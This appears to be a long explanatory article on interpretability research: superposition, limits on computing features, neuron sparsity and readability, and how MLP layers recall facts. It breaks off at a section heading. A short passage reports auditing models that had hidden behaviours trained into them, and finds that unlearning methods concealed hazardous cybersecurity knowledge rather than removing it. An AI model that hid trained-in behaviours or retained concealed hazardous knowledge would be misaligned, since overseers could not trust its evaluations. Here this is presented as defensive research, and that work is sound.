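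It is easier to fit feature directions into a space than to read the features back, because active features interfere with one another. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the interference on each reading at about √(k/d) when k features are active at once in d dimensions. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, 100 active features of strength 1 would disturb each reading by about 0.16, and 1,000 would disturb it by about 0.49, which makes it hard to tell whether a feature is present. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity. A model may represent millions of features, but only a small fraction of them can be active on any one token.

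Toy models from 2022 showed that networks can learn this arrangement by themselves. Researchers trained a small network to compress five features of different importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct all five with a ReLU. When the features were often active, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and ignored the other three. When the features were rare enough, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

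*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out the simplest case in full, with two features in one dimension. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The network stores the difference h = f₁ − f₂ and recovers the features as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). This fails only when both features are active, because they cancel out and h is 0, just as when both are absent. For p = 1%, the method explains 99% of the variance in each feature, while a linear readout of h never explains more than half, however rare the features are. The nonlinearity removes the interference, which is one job MLP neurons could do when they read from a residual stream that holds more features than it has dimensions.

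Toy models show that superposition can happen, but not how common it is in large models. Their designers chose the features in advance, whereas nobody has a list of the features in Llama. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are weak evidence of superposition, because they can arise without it. Shi and colleagues give the example of a network that stores two features in perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to its two neurons. Both neurons respond to both features, although the features don't overlap.

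### Dictionaries larger than the layer

The 512-neuron layer that Bricken and colleagues studied seemed to contain far more than 512 features. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on it, and most entries in the 4,096-entry dictionary they examined in detail had a clear interpretation. The geometry allows even the largest dictionary. The Welch bound implies that at least one pair among 131,072 directions in 512 dimensions must have a cosine of 0.044 or more, which is a small overlap.

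But the researchers chose those dictionary sizes, and a sparse autoencoder uses as many entries as it can. A larger dictionary may therefore split one of the model's features into several. For example, a small dictionary's entry for numbers might become separate entries for years, prices and page numbers. Each could be easy to interpret even if the model represents all numbers with a single feature. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether a model really consists of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They did find similar features in different models, which suggests that the features are not just an accident of one training run.

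Good evaluation scores don't show that a sparse autoencoder has found features the model uses. Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting values did almost as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations. They therefore separate several claims that a dictionary might support. Reading a property from the activations is different from showing that changing it alters the model's behaviour in the expected way, and only the second shows that the model uses the feature.

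The uncertainty is just as large for bigger models. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) cites a count of about twelve million interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but the researchers who found them thought their count was likely still "orders of magnitude short". The size of a dictionary reflects how finely someone has divided up the activations. It doesn't measure how many features the model has, let alone how many it computes.

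### Storing features and computing with them

The exponential counts above apply to storing features, which means keeping their values in a form that can be read. The limits on computing features are much tighter. Computing a feature means working out a value that the input did not already contain in readable form, such as whether two other features are both present.

The standard test case is the logical AND. A single neuron can compute it for two features that are 0 or 1, because ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise. With m features there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so computing the AND of every pair with one neuron each would require about half a million neurons for 1,000 features.

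*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a network in which each neuron reads a random subset of the features and fires if at least two of them are present. The average output of all the neurons that read both feature 3 and feature 8 indicates whether both are present. Other features sometimes activate a few of these neurons, but the average stays close to the right answer if only a handful of features are active at a time. When the input features are themselves in superposition, about m^(2/3) neurons are enough to cover every pair of m features, up to logarithmic factors. With further layers to reduce the errors, a network of width d can emulate a logical circuit of width about d^1.5, which would be 262,144 for d = 4,096.

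These results describe what happens as the number of features, m, grows without limit, and the logarithmic factors can be very large. In the simpler construction, for inputs that are not in superposition, the required width grows like log⁸ m. For 1,000 features, log⁸ m is about five million, which is ten times the number of neurons needed to give each pair its own. If the hidden constants equal 1, the construction starts to save neurons at around 10,000 features, and it needs more features than that if it has to be accurate. Hänni and colleagues also proved that wide networks with random weights make all these ANDs readable. That makes it more plausible that trained networks use something similar, but it isn't evidence that they do.

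Adler and Shavit counted possible tasks to prove a lower limit on a network's size. Suppose a network must be able to rearrange 1,000 features into any order, depending on how someone sets its parameters. There are 1,000! orders, so the parameters must contain at least log₂(1,000!), or about 8,530, bits to distinguish between them. If the parameters form a single square matrix with one bit per entry, the network needs at least 93 neurons, since 93² is the first square above 8,530.

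In general, computing m′ features takes at least on the order of m′ log m′ parameters and √(m′ log m′) neurons, so n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. Adler and Shavit also built networks that nearly reach this limit for ANDs of pairs they choose in advance. These networks exceed d^1.5 partly because they restore every value to exactly 0 or 1 after each stage, a difference that *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) also points out.

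| | Storing features | Computing features |
|---|---|---|
| Growth with n neurons | exponential | at most about n²/log n |
| n = 14,336 | 4 × 10¹⁵ (overlap up to 0.1) | about 15 million (if the constant is 1) |

The last figure is only a rough guide, since Llama's matrices are not square and the true constant is unknown. The comparison is consistent with the result that m^(2/3) neurons can compute every AND, even though that is more than n² outputs, because computing every pair requires no parameters to specify which pairs to compute. That choice comes later, when the model has to pick out the few ANDs it needs.

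This limit applies to a network of any structure, including attention. It depends on the number of parameters, and a parameter in a query matrix counts as much as one in an MLP. The limit implies that MLP layers have a large share of the capacity for computing features because they hold a large share of the parameters, which is already the first of the four claims.

Other results suggest that neurons are scarcer than room in the residual stream. Li and colleagues calculated how wide a vector must be for threshold neurons to compute the AND of any two features it stores, with a separate neuron for each pair. For a million features with 20 active at once, their formulas give a width between 3,200 and 5,400, depending on how each neuron's threshold is set and on whether all answers must probably be right or the expected number of errors must be close to zero. Llama's 4,096 dimensions fall in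 this range. The model stores its features less tidily than the random directions in this calculation, but a stream of that width is at least roughly sufficient. However, Llama has far too few neurons to give each of the 500 billion pairs its own. *Compressed Computation* (2025) also reports that neurons were the bottleneck in a small network trained on the all-pairs task.

Training may not find such solutions. In one toy problem, a network with 50 neurons has to compute the ReLU of 100 rarely active features. An early network seemed to succeed, but it depended on a connection that mixed the inputs with the outputs, and its neurons were not really sharing the work. Without that connection and with the usual squared error, the network learned half the features perfectly and did not learn the others. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) raised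 the errors to the fourth power instead, which penalizes a few large errors more than many small ones. The network then learned all 100 features about equally well. So gradient descent can find ways for neurons to share computation, but in this case only under a loss that discourages leaving any feature unlearned. Language models train on a different loss, the log-probability of the next token.

### Measured dimensions

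Instead of asking how many dimensions a vector could use, researchers can measure how many it does use. They record the vector on many tokens and find the perpendicular directions along which it varies, with the variance λ_i along each. Counting every direction with any variance would give almost all of them, so researchers weight them. In *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (Jha and Reagen, 2025), two measures are important. With p_i as direction i's share of the total variance, they are

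participation ratio = 1 / Σ p_i²

entropy rank = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

The entropy rank and the participation ratio both equal n if the variance is spread evenly over n directions. Otherwise they can differ widely. Suppose one direction has a variance of 100 and a hundred others have a variance of 1 each. The vector varies in 101 directions, but its entropy rank is 20 and its participation ratio is about 4. A claim that a layer "uses" a certain number of dimensions therefore means little unless we know which measure was used.

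*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, first posted in 2025, found that attention outputs have an effective dimension of about 60% of the residual stream's width, compared with around 90% for MLP outputs and the stream itself. The pattern held across several model families and datasets. In a stream of 4,096 dimensions, these shares would be about 2,500 and 3,700. Attention outputs have a lower dimension because different heads write into overlapping subspaces. The architecture doesn't require this, since each of Llama's 32 heads can write in up to 128 dimensions, and together they could fill all 32 × 128 = 4,096.

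Those figures are for the vectors that a layer adds to the stream. Jha and Reagen measured the MLP activations before the down projection. They trained small Llama-style models with MLPs of different widths, from one to eight times the width of the stream. These are the median results across layers for the model with 250 million parameters, whose stream has 768 dimensions:

| Neurons per layer | Entropy rank | Participation ratio |
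|---|---|---|
| 768 | 221 | 20 |
| 1,536 | 655 | 65 |
| 3,072 | 717 | 29 |
| 6,144 | 1,777 | 80 |

The entropy rank of 1,777 is more than twice the width of the stream, so the activations extend into many more dimensions than their input has. Across the three model sizes Jha and Reagen studied, the entropy rank grew almost in proportion to the number of neurons, while the participation ratio grew more slowly and erratically, roughly with the square root of the width. They conclude that extra neurons mostly add directions with little variance. Such directions can still be important. For example, a neuron that fires on one rare name adds almost nothing to the total variance but may be essential when that name comes up.

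*NerVE* (Jha and Reagen, 2026) compares the vectors just before and just after the nonlinearity. In GPT-2 models that Jha and Reagen trained, most of the variance before the nonlinearity lay in a few directions, and afterwards it was spread over many more. The size of the effect depended on the activation function, the placement of the normalisation and the training algorithm, which is a reason not to treat it as a measure of how much computation a layer does.

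Dimension is also a poor measure of computation for simpler reasons. A layer that copied the stream unchanged would have a very high-dimensional output but compute nothing, while a layer that worked out whether a number is prime would need only one dimension for the answer. An MLP with random weights also maps its input nonlinearly into new directions, though it has learned nothing. Adding neurons can even make a model worse if training goes wrong. In one set-up, widening the MLP from 768 neurons to about 2,000 made almost all the variance collapse into one or two directions, and perplexity rose from 27 to over 1,400. With a change that kept the weights well scaled, the wider layer reached a perplexity of 25 and beat the narrow one. A very low dimension can therefore be a sign of failure, but a higher dimension doesn't show that a layer computes more.

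Comparing attention outputs with MLP outputs is especially likely to mislead, because an attention head's output does not show how much computation went into choosing what to copy. The head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that picks out the foreign city from a list has to compare each city with a country. If it then copied only a marker for "this one", its output would vary along only one dimension.

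## How many neurons matter at once, and whether each has a readable job

By 2023, much of the field had given up on reading single neurons. Bricken and colleagues wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". They rated neurons from their one-layer model on a rubric with a maximum of 14, and the median neuron scored 0. According to Cammarata, a 0 meant the rater could not form any hypothesis about the neuron. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, also from 2023, an OpenAI team had GPT-4 describe each neuron in a GPT-2 model and then predict the neuron's activations from the description alone. Cammarata, who had started that project, reports that about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

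In October 2026 Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of the neurons in a modern language model have one main job. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the models, tools and definitions changed in between. Ratings also varied widely in the early years. A year before reporting the median rating of 0, much the same Anthropic group had quickly found clear explanations for 35% of the neurons in ordinary models.

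Some of the disagreement since then comes from mixing up three questions: whether a model's activity is sparse, meaning it needs only a few neurons at a time; whether a sentence or two can describe when each neuron fires and what it adds; and whether those descriptions are enough to explain what the model does. A yes to one doesn't guarantee a yes to the next. A model could use only a few neurons at a time that nobody can describe, or every neuron could have a clear description while the behaviour depends on how thousands of them combine.

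### Two hundred neurons and a verb

The sentence about the athlete and the managers comes from a test of subject-verb agreement with four sentence patterns. In the simplest, "The parents" calls for "are" and "The parent" for "is". Harder ones put other words between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". Arora and colleagues used the test to find out how many neurons in Llama 3.1 8B the choice of verb depends on. For each pattern they did the following:

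1. They took 300 pairs of sentence openings that differ in whether the relevant noun is singular or plural, and recorded every neuron's activation at every position in both.
2. They estimated how much the gap between the logits of the two verb forms would change if a neuron's activation rose by one unit, and multiplied this by the difference between the neuron's two activations. If a neuron has an activation of 3 for "athlete" and 1 for "athletes", and each unit adds 0.2 to the gap, its score is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4.
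3. They averaged the scores over all pairs and kept the highest-scoring neurons, trying many different circuit sizes.
4. On 40 new pairs, they measured each circuit's faithfulness and completeness, replacing the activations of ablated neurons with averages.

Estimating the effect of one unit is difficult because the slope at a single point can be misleading in a nonlinear network. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages the slope over several points between the two activations, in this case ten. Arora and colleagues got better results with RelP, which treats the model as linear around the given sentence. RelP holds fixed the number that RMSNorm divides by, the attention patterns, and the factor 1/(1 + e^−z) in SiLU. Where the model multiplies two varying numbers, as in a gated neuron, RelP halves the slopes. Without the halving, each factor in 3 × 4 = 12 would get credit for the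 full 12, for a total of 24. Arora and colleagues used the linear version only to choose neurons and tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

With integrated gradients, circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits of MLP outputs, but still somewhat larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder features. RelP closed the remaining gap, and about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. Tests on two Gemma 2 models gave similar results, as did a version in which the researchers chose neurons without using the paired sentences.

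A neuron active at two positions counts twice here. If each word is one token, "The athlete that the managers like" produces 6 × 458,752 activations, or about 2.75 million, so the 200 are about one in 14,000 of them.

But the 200 neurons do not produce the verb alone. The average activations of the other neurons still contain whatever the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb is due. The 200 add the part that varies, which is whether the verb is singular or plural. All the attention heads also keep running. RelP holds the attention patterns fixed, so it does not count a neuron's role in helping a head find the subject. The circuits still worked when the model recomputed those patterns, possibly because the subject always stands in the same place within a sentence template, so a head can find it with average inputs. Finding the subject this way would be harder in ordinary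 text.

Arora and colleagues also tested attention outputs, which needed larger circuits. This is only weak evidence that attention does less of the computation, because attention outputs, like MLP outputs, have no privileged basis.

Connections were far less sparse than neurons. Arora and colleagues scored the links between the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and removed the weakest. They needed to keep about 100,000 links, or around 100 per starting neuron, to get more than 80% faithfulness. A diagram with that many links would take far longer to read than a list of 200 neurons, which a person could get through in an afternoon.

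### How many neurons one token needs

Agreement is a choice between two words, but Tigges and colleagues, a team at Goodfire that includes Cammarata, measured how many neurons a model needs to predict the next token in general. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The experts its router picks for a token together have 4,096 neurons per layer. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) describes the procedure. In each layer, the team kept the 320 expert neurons with the strongest activations and set the rest to zero, but didn't change the one expert that always runs. This removed 92.2% of the expert activations and raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

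If the loss starts at 2 (in natural logarithms), a 2.9% rise adds 0.058. The model then typically gives the correct next token about 6% less probability, for example 47% instead of 50%.

It may seem odd that a layer can lose so many activations and hardly change. Suppose 320 neurons have an activation of 10 and the other 3,776 have an activation of 1, with writing vectors of equal length in random directions. The weak neurons together have more activation than the strong ones, 3,776 against 3,200. But nearly perpendicular vectors add up by their squares, so the weak neurons supply only about 11% of the squared length of the layer's output. (These numbers are invented. The real distribution of activations will be less tidy.)

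The neurons that a model can do without differ from token to token, so the result does not mean that 92% of them are unnecessary. A neuron that is inactive in a passage about cooking may be essential in one about tax law. The average loss can also be small even when the effect on something rare is large. Tigges and colleagues also discuss restoring reasoning with double-negative activations, where the gate and linear readings are both negative, which suggests that the plain rule of keeping only the strongest activations had damaged reasoning. Double-negative activations are usually small, so that rule discards most of them.

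The 92.2% figure also leaves out the always-on expert. inneratom-ai counted that expert's 512 neurons, all of which stayed on, and found that the model kept 832 of 4,608 neurons per layer, or about 18%. If all the neurons are ranked together, the model needs only 12% of them, or about 550 per layer, to stay within the same rise in loss. Over 40 layers, that is roughly 22,000 neurons for each token, well more than the 12,800 expert neurons in Goodfire's test.

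inneratom-ai applied this test to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Seventeen of them were dense and six were mixtures of experts. The permitted rise in loss was always 2.9%, and the quantity of interest was how many neurons a model had to keep on each token. In all four dense families the share of neurons fell as the models grew. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for instance, it went from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons rose in every family:

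| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest and needs 20.5 times as many. The number needed grew roughly as the total to the power 0.84 between these two models. Some of the increase comes from the large model having 62 layers while the small one has 18, so the number needed per layer grew about sixfold, from 780 to 4,600.

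Larger models are therefore sparser for the purpose of saving computation, because they use a smaller share of their neurons for each token and the rest can be skipped. But someone who wants to read everything a model used to produce one token would still face 286,000 neurons, which is too many for a person to read.

Two features of the test may inflate the neuron counts. Bigger models have a lower loss, so 2.9% of it is a smaller amount and therefore a stricter standard. The test also ranks neurons by activation alone, though a neuron with a modest activation and a long writing vector can add more to the stream than one with a high activation and a short vector. A better ranking would probably reduce the number of neurons needed. Neither effect seems likely to account for a twentyfold increase.

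The figures of 200 neurons for a verb and tens or hundreds of thousands for a token are compatible because they come from different tests. Arora and colleagues replace the activations of the neurons they leave out with averages, and need to preserve only the difference between two logits. The Goodfire test sets the left-out neurons to zero, and has to preserve the probabilities of all possible next words as well as any information that later tokens will need from this one.

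### Whether the first polysemantic neurons were a misreading

Cammarata's argument about readable jobs begins with InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier. Its most famous polysemantic neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape they share, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

In a second classic example, a car feature in one layer seemed to spread into several dog neurons in the next. Researchers, including Cammarata, concluded that the network was storing "car" in a combination of unrelated neurons for later layers to read. This became the standard illustration of superposition. Cammarata has since re-examined the network and found that no later neuron reads that combination. Cammarata also knows of no other published circuit with this structure.

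The last layer of InceptionV1 had appeared to be the least readable, with almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata attributes this to the architecture, and retrained the network with newer changes designed to help deep layers learn. The retrained network had the same size and training data, but 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were readable too. In the small networks, neurons covered broader concepts, rather than combining unrelated things as the superposition hypothesis suggests they would when a network is short of neurons. For example, one neuron might respond to all kinds of car, while a larger network had separate neurons for many of them.

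For the mixtures that remain, Cammarata proposes a process called recursive generalization, in which a neuron acquires new meanings close to the ones it already has. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated, but following the neuron through training would show how the second grew out of the first.

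The 90% estimate comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a dense model, and applies to poles, where a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. Cammarata puts the share of poles with a single main job at about 90%, although many of these also have minor side jobs close to the main one. Roughly 7% combine two jobs that are related, and Cammarata cannot yet explain the other 2–4%. Results were similar in much larger models such as Kimi K3. If a neuron's two poles were independent, both would have one main job in only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of neurons, and those two jobs could be unrelated, as with the neuron for the Pacific Northwest and the East Coast.

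Cammarata warns against relying much on the exact percentage, which depends on how weak an activation one still counts. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and whether this is one job or several is a matter of taste. An automated tool attributed some unrelated jobs to that neuron because it only looked at earlier text, when the neuron was often detecting that the next word was "boat".

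The retrained image networks are the best evidence in this case, because Cammarata changed the suspected cause, the architecture, and the apparent superposition went away. They show that architecture can produce what looks like superposition, but not that language models have none. An image classifier usually has about a thousand categories, so it has far fewer things to represent than a language model. Another weakness of the growth story is that a chain of small, sensible steps can connect almost any two concepts, so a motivated reader may find a link wherever one is wanted. One way to check would be to show raters both real and randomly assembled mixtures, without telling them which were which, and count how often they found a connection in each. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the 90% figure.

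### Predicting when a neuron fires

Descriptions of neurons had improved well before this argument was made. In 2024, Choi and colleagues reported that their descriptions of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were similar in quality to a human expert's on automated measures. For each neuron, a model wrote 20 candidate descriptions. A second model then tried to predict the neuron's activations from each one, and the researchers kept the description that gave the best predictions.

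Tigges and colleagues object to judging a neuron only by the texts that activate it, because the verdict depends on what counts as one concept. Instead, they trace which earlier neurons caused each strong activation and which later neurons it affected. They then group activations that involve similar connections and call each group a mode. Texts that look unrelated belong to the same mode if the model processes them through similar connections.

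Most neurons had one mode, or several modes of which one mattered far more than the others. Other neurons had a few modes. For example, a neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic. Their claim is about activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, where they find neurons have most of their influence.

They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions, which they tested in three ways.

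A judge model read a description of a neuron and decided whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. That is an easy test, because a passage about Denver is easy to tell from a random one. The judge would do worse if the alternative were a passage about Utah. Even with 95% accuracy, most of its flags would be wrong for a neuron that rarely fires. If a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000 and the judge is right about 95% of passages of either kind, then out of 100,000 passages it would correctly flag 95 of the 100 in which the neuron fires. It would also flag nearly 5,000 in which the neuron doesn't fire, so fewer than one flag in 50 would be right.

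The second test is more demanding. Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then put back activations that a model had simulated token by token from the description. Where the neuron fires strongly, this undid 73% of the damage that any simulation could undo. For example, if removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.10 and no simulation could undo more than 0.08 of that, a score of 73% would mean undoing 0.058. Even so, to recover this much, a description has to capture something the model uses, not just sound plausible.

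In the third test, agents used the descriptions to write new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens. This is evidence that the descriptions do more than summarise the examples they came from.

All of these results are for a single mixture-of-experts model, and the router may explain part of them. inneratom-ai found that expert neurons look unusually selective, activating most strongly on few distinct tokens, but only among the tokens the router sends them. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with k-means, a simple clustering algorithm, instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The grouping itself can make a neuron look specialized, for example if the neuron receives only legal text. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Goodfire's model, and the same explanation may not apply there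 because the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

### Reading what a neuron writes

Shone and Dunlap look at what a neuron adds to the stream, and find much less confusion there than among its inputs.

Their example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It adds "John" when the text is about either John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, or the author of the fourth Gospel. This is a textbook polysemantic neuron if judged by its inputs, but it has one job if judged by its output. The description by Choi and colleagues, which covers when the neuron fires, doesn't mention John. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds a multiple of −w, where w is its writing vector, and the direction for "John" is therefore the opposite of w.

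To translate a writing vector into words, Shone and Dunlap use the J-lens. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, gives a plain account of the measurement behind it. One nudges the residual stream at some layer and records how the stream at the final layer moves in response. Averaged over many positions and prompts, the responses form a matrix J for that layer. Multiplying by the unembedding U then turns a neuron's vector into one score for each token:

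scores = U J w

Without J, the formula would give only the neuron's direct effect on the logits. J also accounts for what later layers typically do with the vector, which makes a large difference for neurons in early layers.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

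This standard differs from Cammarata's. A neuron meets it if it adds one thing at a time, however many kinds of text activate it. The standard suits a researcher who wants to know how a neuron affects the prediction, but predicting when the neuron will activate still requires a description of its inputs. The J-lens works in tokens, and the token "John" can refer to many people. Some other part of the model must distinguish the saint from the password cracker, or the text after the name would make no sense. J is also an average over prompts, so it can miss an effect that a vector has only in an unusual context.

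Shone and Dunlap's second finding is that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. If a neuron in layer 28 adds a vector that means "John", the same vector would mean about the same in most other layers. This is their answer to the objection that representations seem to change from layer to layer. The architecture offers some reason to expect stability. Layer 28 reads what layer 10 wrote and what layer 27 has just added with the same matrices, and has an easier task if both follow the same conventions. (A third finding, on how neurons share the recall of facts, concerns storage.)

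### From readable neurons to explained behaviour

Reactions to Cammarata's essay ranged from enthusiasm to exasperation. According to *Media Monitor*'s summary of MIT Technology Review's article, Chris Potts of Stanford University calls the essay little more than a hunch and thinks it makes none of the underlying problems easier. Potts does not oppose work on neurons, and gave feedback on a draft of Arora and colleagues' paper. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the overall picture much. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models, and worries that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression.

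Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be right. There is no agreed way to measure how much of a model people understand, so Hilton's 0.01% is best read as a rough statement of how much is left to understand. Cammarata's 90% is the share of neurons that someone can label. Understanding a behaviour also requires knowing why these neurons fired together, how they affected one another, and which of them the answer depended on. Cammarata acknowledges that some readers took the claims too far and that it is not yet known how much combinations of neurons matter.

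Small errors in the descriptions also add up. Suppose a decision depends on 20 neurons, and a reader using their descriptions predicts each neuron correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others. All 20 predictions will be right only 36% of the time. Neurons often overlap in what they do, so a single mistake may do no harm, but the reader can't know in advance which mistakes matter.

Arora and colleagues write that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. In their study of questions about state capitals, their method found 257 neurons, and they picked 23 of them by hand. They want better ways to group neurons and describe the groups. Descriptions of neurons also leave out attention.

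testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, proposes a simple standard, which is that an explanation should predict a model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does. On familiar text the prompt already gives a lot away. If a passage mentions Denver and Boulder, it is no surprise that a Colorado neuron fires or that the model brings up Colorado. The post therefore asks which texts Goodfire's results rest on, and suggests harder ones:

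- patterns that the model has never seen and has to learn from the prompt itself
- random words strung together
- odd tokens that are known to make models behave strangely
- system prompts and other documents to which training gave special weight
- attempts to get around a model's safety training

Tasks that require a model to learn a new pattern from the prompt would be especially informative about where computation happens, because they depend on comparing different parts of the text. In such a task, every neuron could do its usual, readable job while the attention patterns did something new.

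Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether neurons are useful for detecting harmful text and steering models. They picked neurons by what makes them fire and what they write to the residual stream, using either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search, without training anything on labelled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword and similarity search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' writing vectors to the residual stream changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

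They also compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the originals, which helped an auditor find behaviours that somebody had deliberately trained into a model and hidden. They then examined models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and the neurons helped to show how. None of this requires a full account of the model, because a neuron can help people detect or change a behaviour even if the computation around it remains obscure.

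## How MLP layers store and recall facts, and how much attention stores

A neuron that adds "John" when the text is about the author of the fourth Gospel holds part of a fact in its weights. In 2021, Geva and colleagues proposed reading whole MLP layers this way, as key-value memories. A neuron's reading vector is its key, which matches some pattern in the residual stream. Its writing vector is its value, which the neuron adds to the stream when the pattern is present. Attention heads also have keys and values, but they compute them from each text, while an MLP's are fixed weights.

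Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, describes an idealised case with the basketball player Michael Jordan. At the token "Jordan", the stream contains a direction for the surname and another, added by attention, for "Michael". Suppose each has the value 1 if present and 0 if not. A neuron that uses the up projection to compute ReLU(michael + jordan − 1) then fires for Michael Jordan but not for Michael Smith or Keith Jordan. If its writing vector in the down projection is the sum of the directions for "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls", it adds both facts to the stream at once.

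A model doesn't have enough neurons to represent each person with a separate one, so the same neuron has to help represent more than one person. This makes recall in real models much harder to trace.

### From "Michael Jordan" to "basketball"

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind tried to follow it in a series of posts called *Fact Finding* (2023). They used Pythia 2.8B, an open model with plain MLPs, and about 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. For the text "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", recall goes roughly like this (layer numbers start at 0):

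1. At "Jordan", attention heads in layers 0 and 1 attend to the previous token and copy over "Michael". The stream now holds the sum of a first-name vector and a surname vector.
2. The MLPs in layers 2 to 6 turn this sum into a direction that stands for basketball.
3. At "of", head 20 in layer 16 attends back to "Jordan" and copies the sport, which raises the logit of "basketball".

Geva and colleagues described a similar sequence in 2023. They blocked attention between chosen positions, a few layers at a time, and checked when the prediction got worse. Early MLP layers added many attributes of the subject at its last token, and later attention heads extracted the one that answered the question.

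The order matters because a token can't attend to the tokens after it. When the MLPs process "Jordan", the words "plays the sport of" are still to come, so these layers have to add Jordan's sport, team and other attributes without any information about which one will be relevant. Attention selects the relevant attribute later. In Pythia, the MLP in layer 1 also seems to help with this selection. It has little effect on which sport the model recalls, but it helps the later head detect whether the name belongs to an athlete.

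The team then studied the second step by itself. Five MLP layers that received only the summed name vectors still gave the right sport for 86% of the athletes, after some data filtering. This step is hard because different athletes can share a first name or surname. Suppose a neuron adds a number for the first name to a number for the surname and fires if the sum exceeds a threshold θ. If it fires for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, another basketball player, their two sums add up to more than 2θ. The sums for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan add up to the same total, so the neuron must also fire for at least one of them.

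One way around this is to let many neurons share the work. Each would detect a different set of athletes and make some mistakes, but the mistakes would cancel out while the right answers added up. This hypothesis makes three predictions, and none of them held:

- The five layers should work side by side. In fact, cutting the connections between them did clear damage, especially those that started at layer 2.
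- The same neurons should matter for everything the model knows about one person. The researchers ablated neurons one at a time and compared the effects on nine facts about Jordan. The effects were hardly correlated, except for the years of his NBA draft and of an Olympic Games.
- Neurons that write to the later head should themselves detect the combination of names. The team measured this by taking a neuron's activation for Michael Jordan, subtracting its averages for other Michaels and for other Jordans, and adding its average for everyone else. An AND gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, while a neuron that just adds up the two names gives 0. By this measure, the neurons that wrote to the head produced only about 23% of the effect themselves (the median across athletes). Earlier neurons had already computed the rest.

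The alternative hypothesis was that early layers scramble each name into a vector nearly perpendicular to those of similar names, and later layers use that vector to look up the fact. Once the vector for Michael Jordan no longer resembles the one for Michael Duncan, a single neuron can detect a whole list of basketball players without the problem above. The MLPs did break up the additive structure of the names much more than MLPs with shuffled weights did. The early layers also did more than scramble. They responded more strongly to known names than to unknown ones, and a simple classifier could read the sport from the stream more accurately with each layer, though with a marked jump at layer 5.

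Layer 5 contains a neuron that fires more for baseball players than for other athletes. When the researchers replaced its activation with the average, the model's loss on baseball players rose from 0.167 to 0.284. The neuron seems to have other functions too, since on Wikipedia it also fired on the word "External" in "External Links".

The team said they had "mostly failed" at the ambitious version of their goal, which was to work out how the five layers store the facts. They did narrow down where the lookup happens, at least for two-token names and three possible answers in one fairly small model.

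### Tracing and editing

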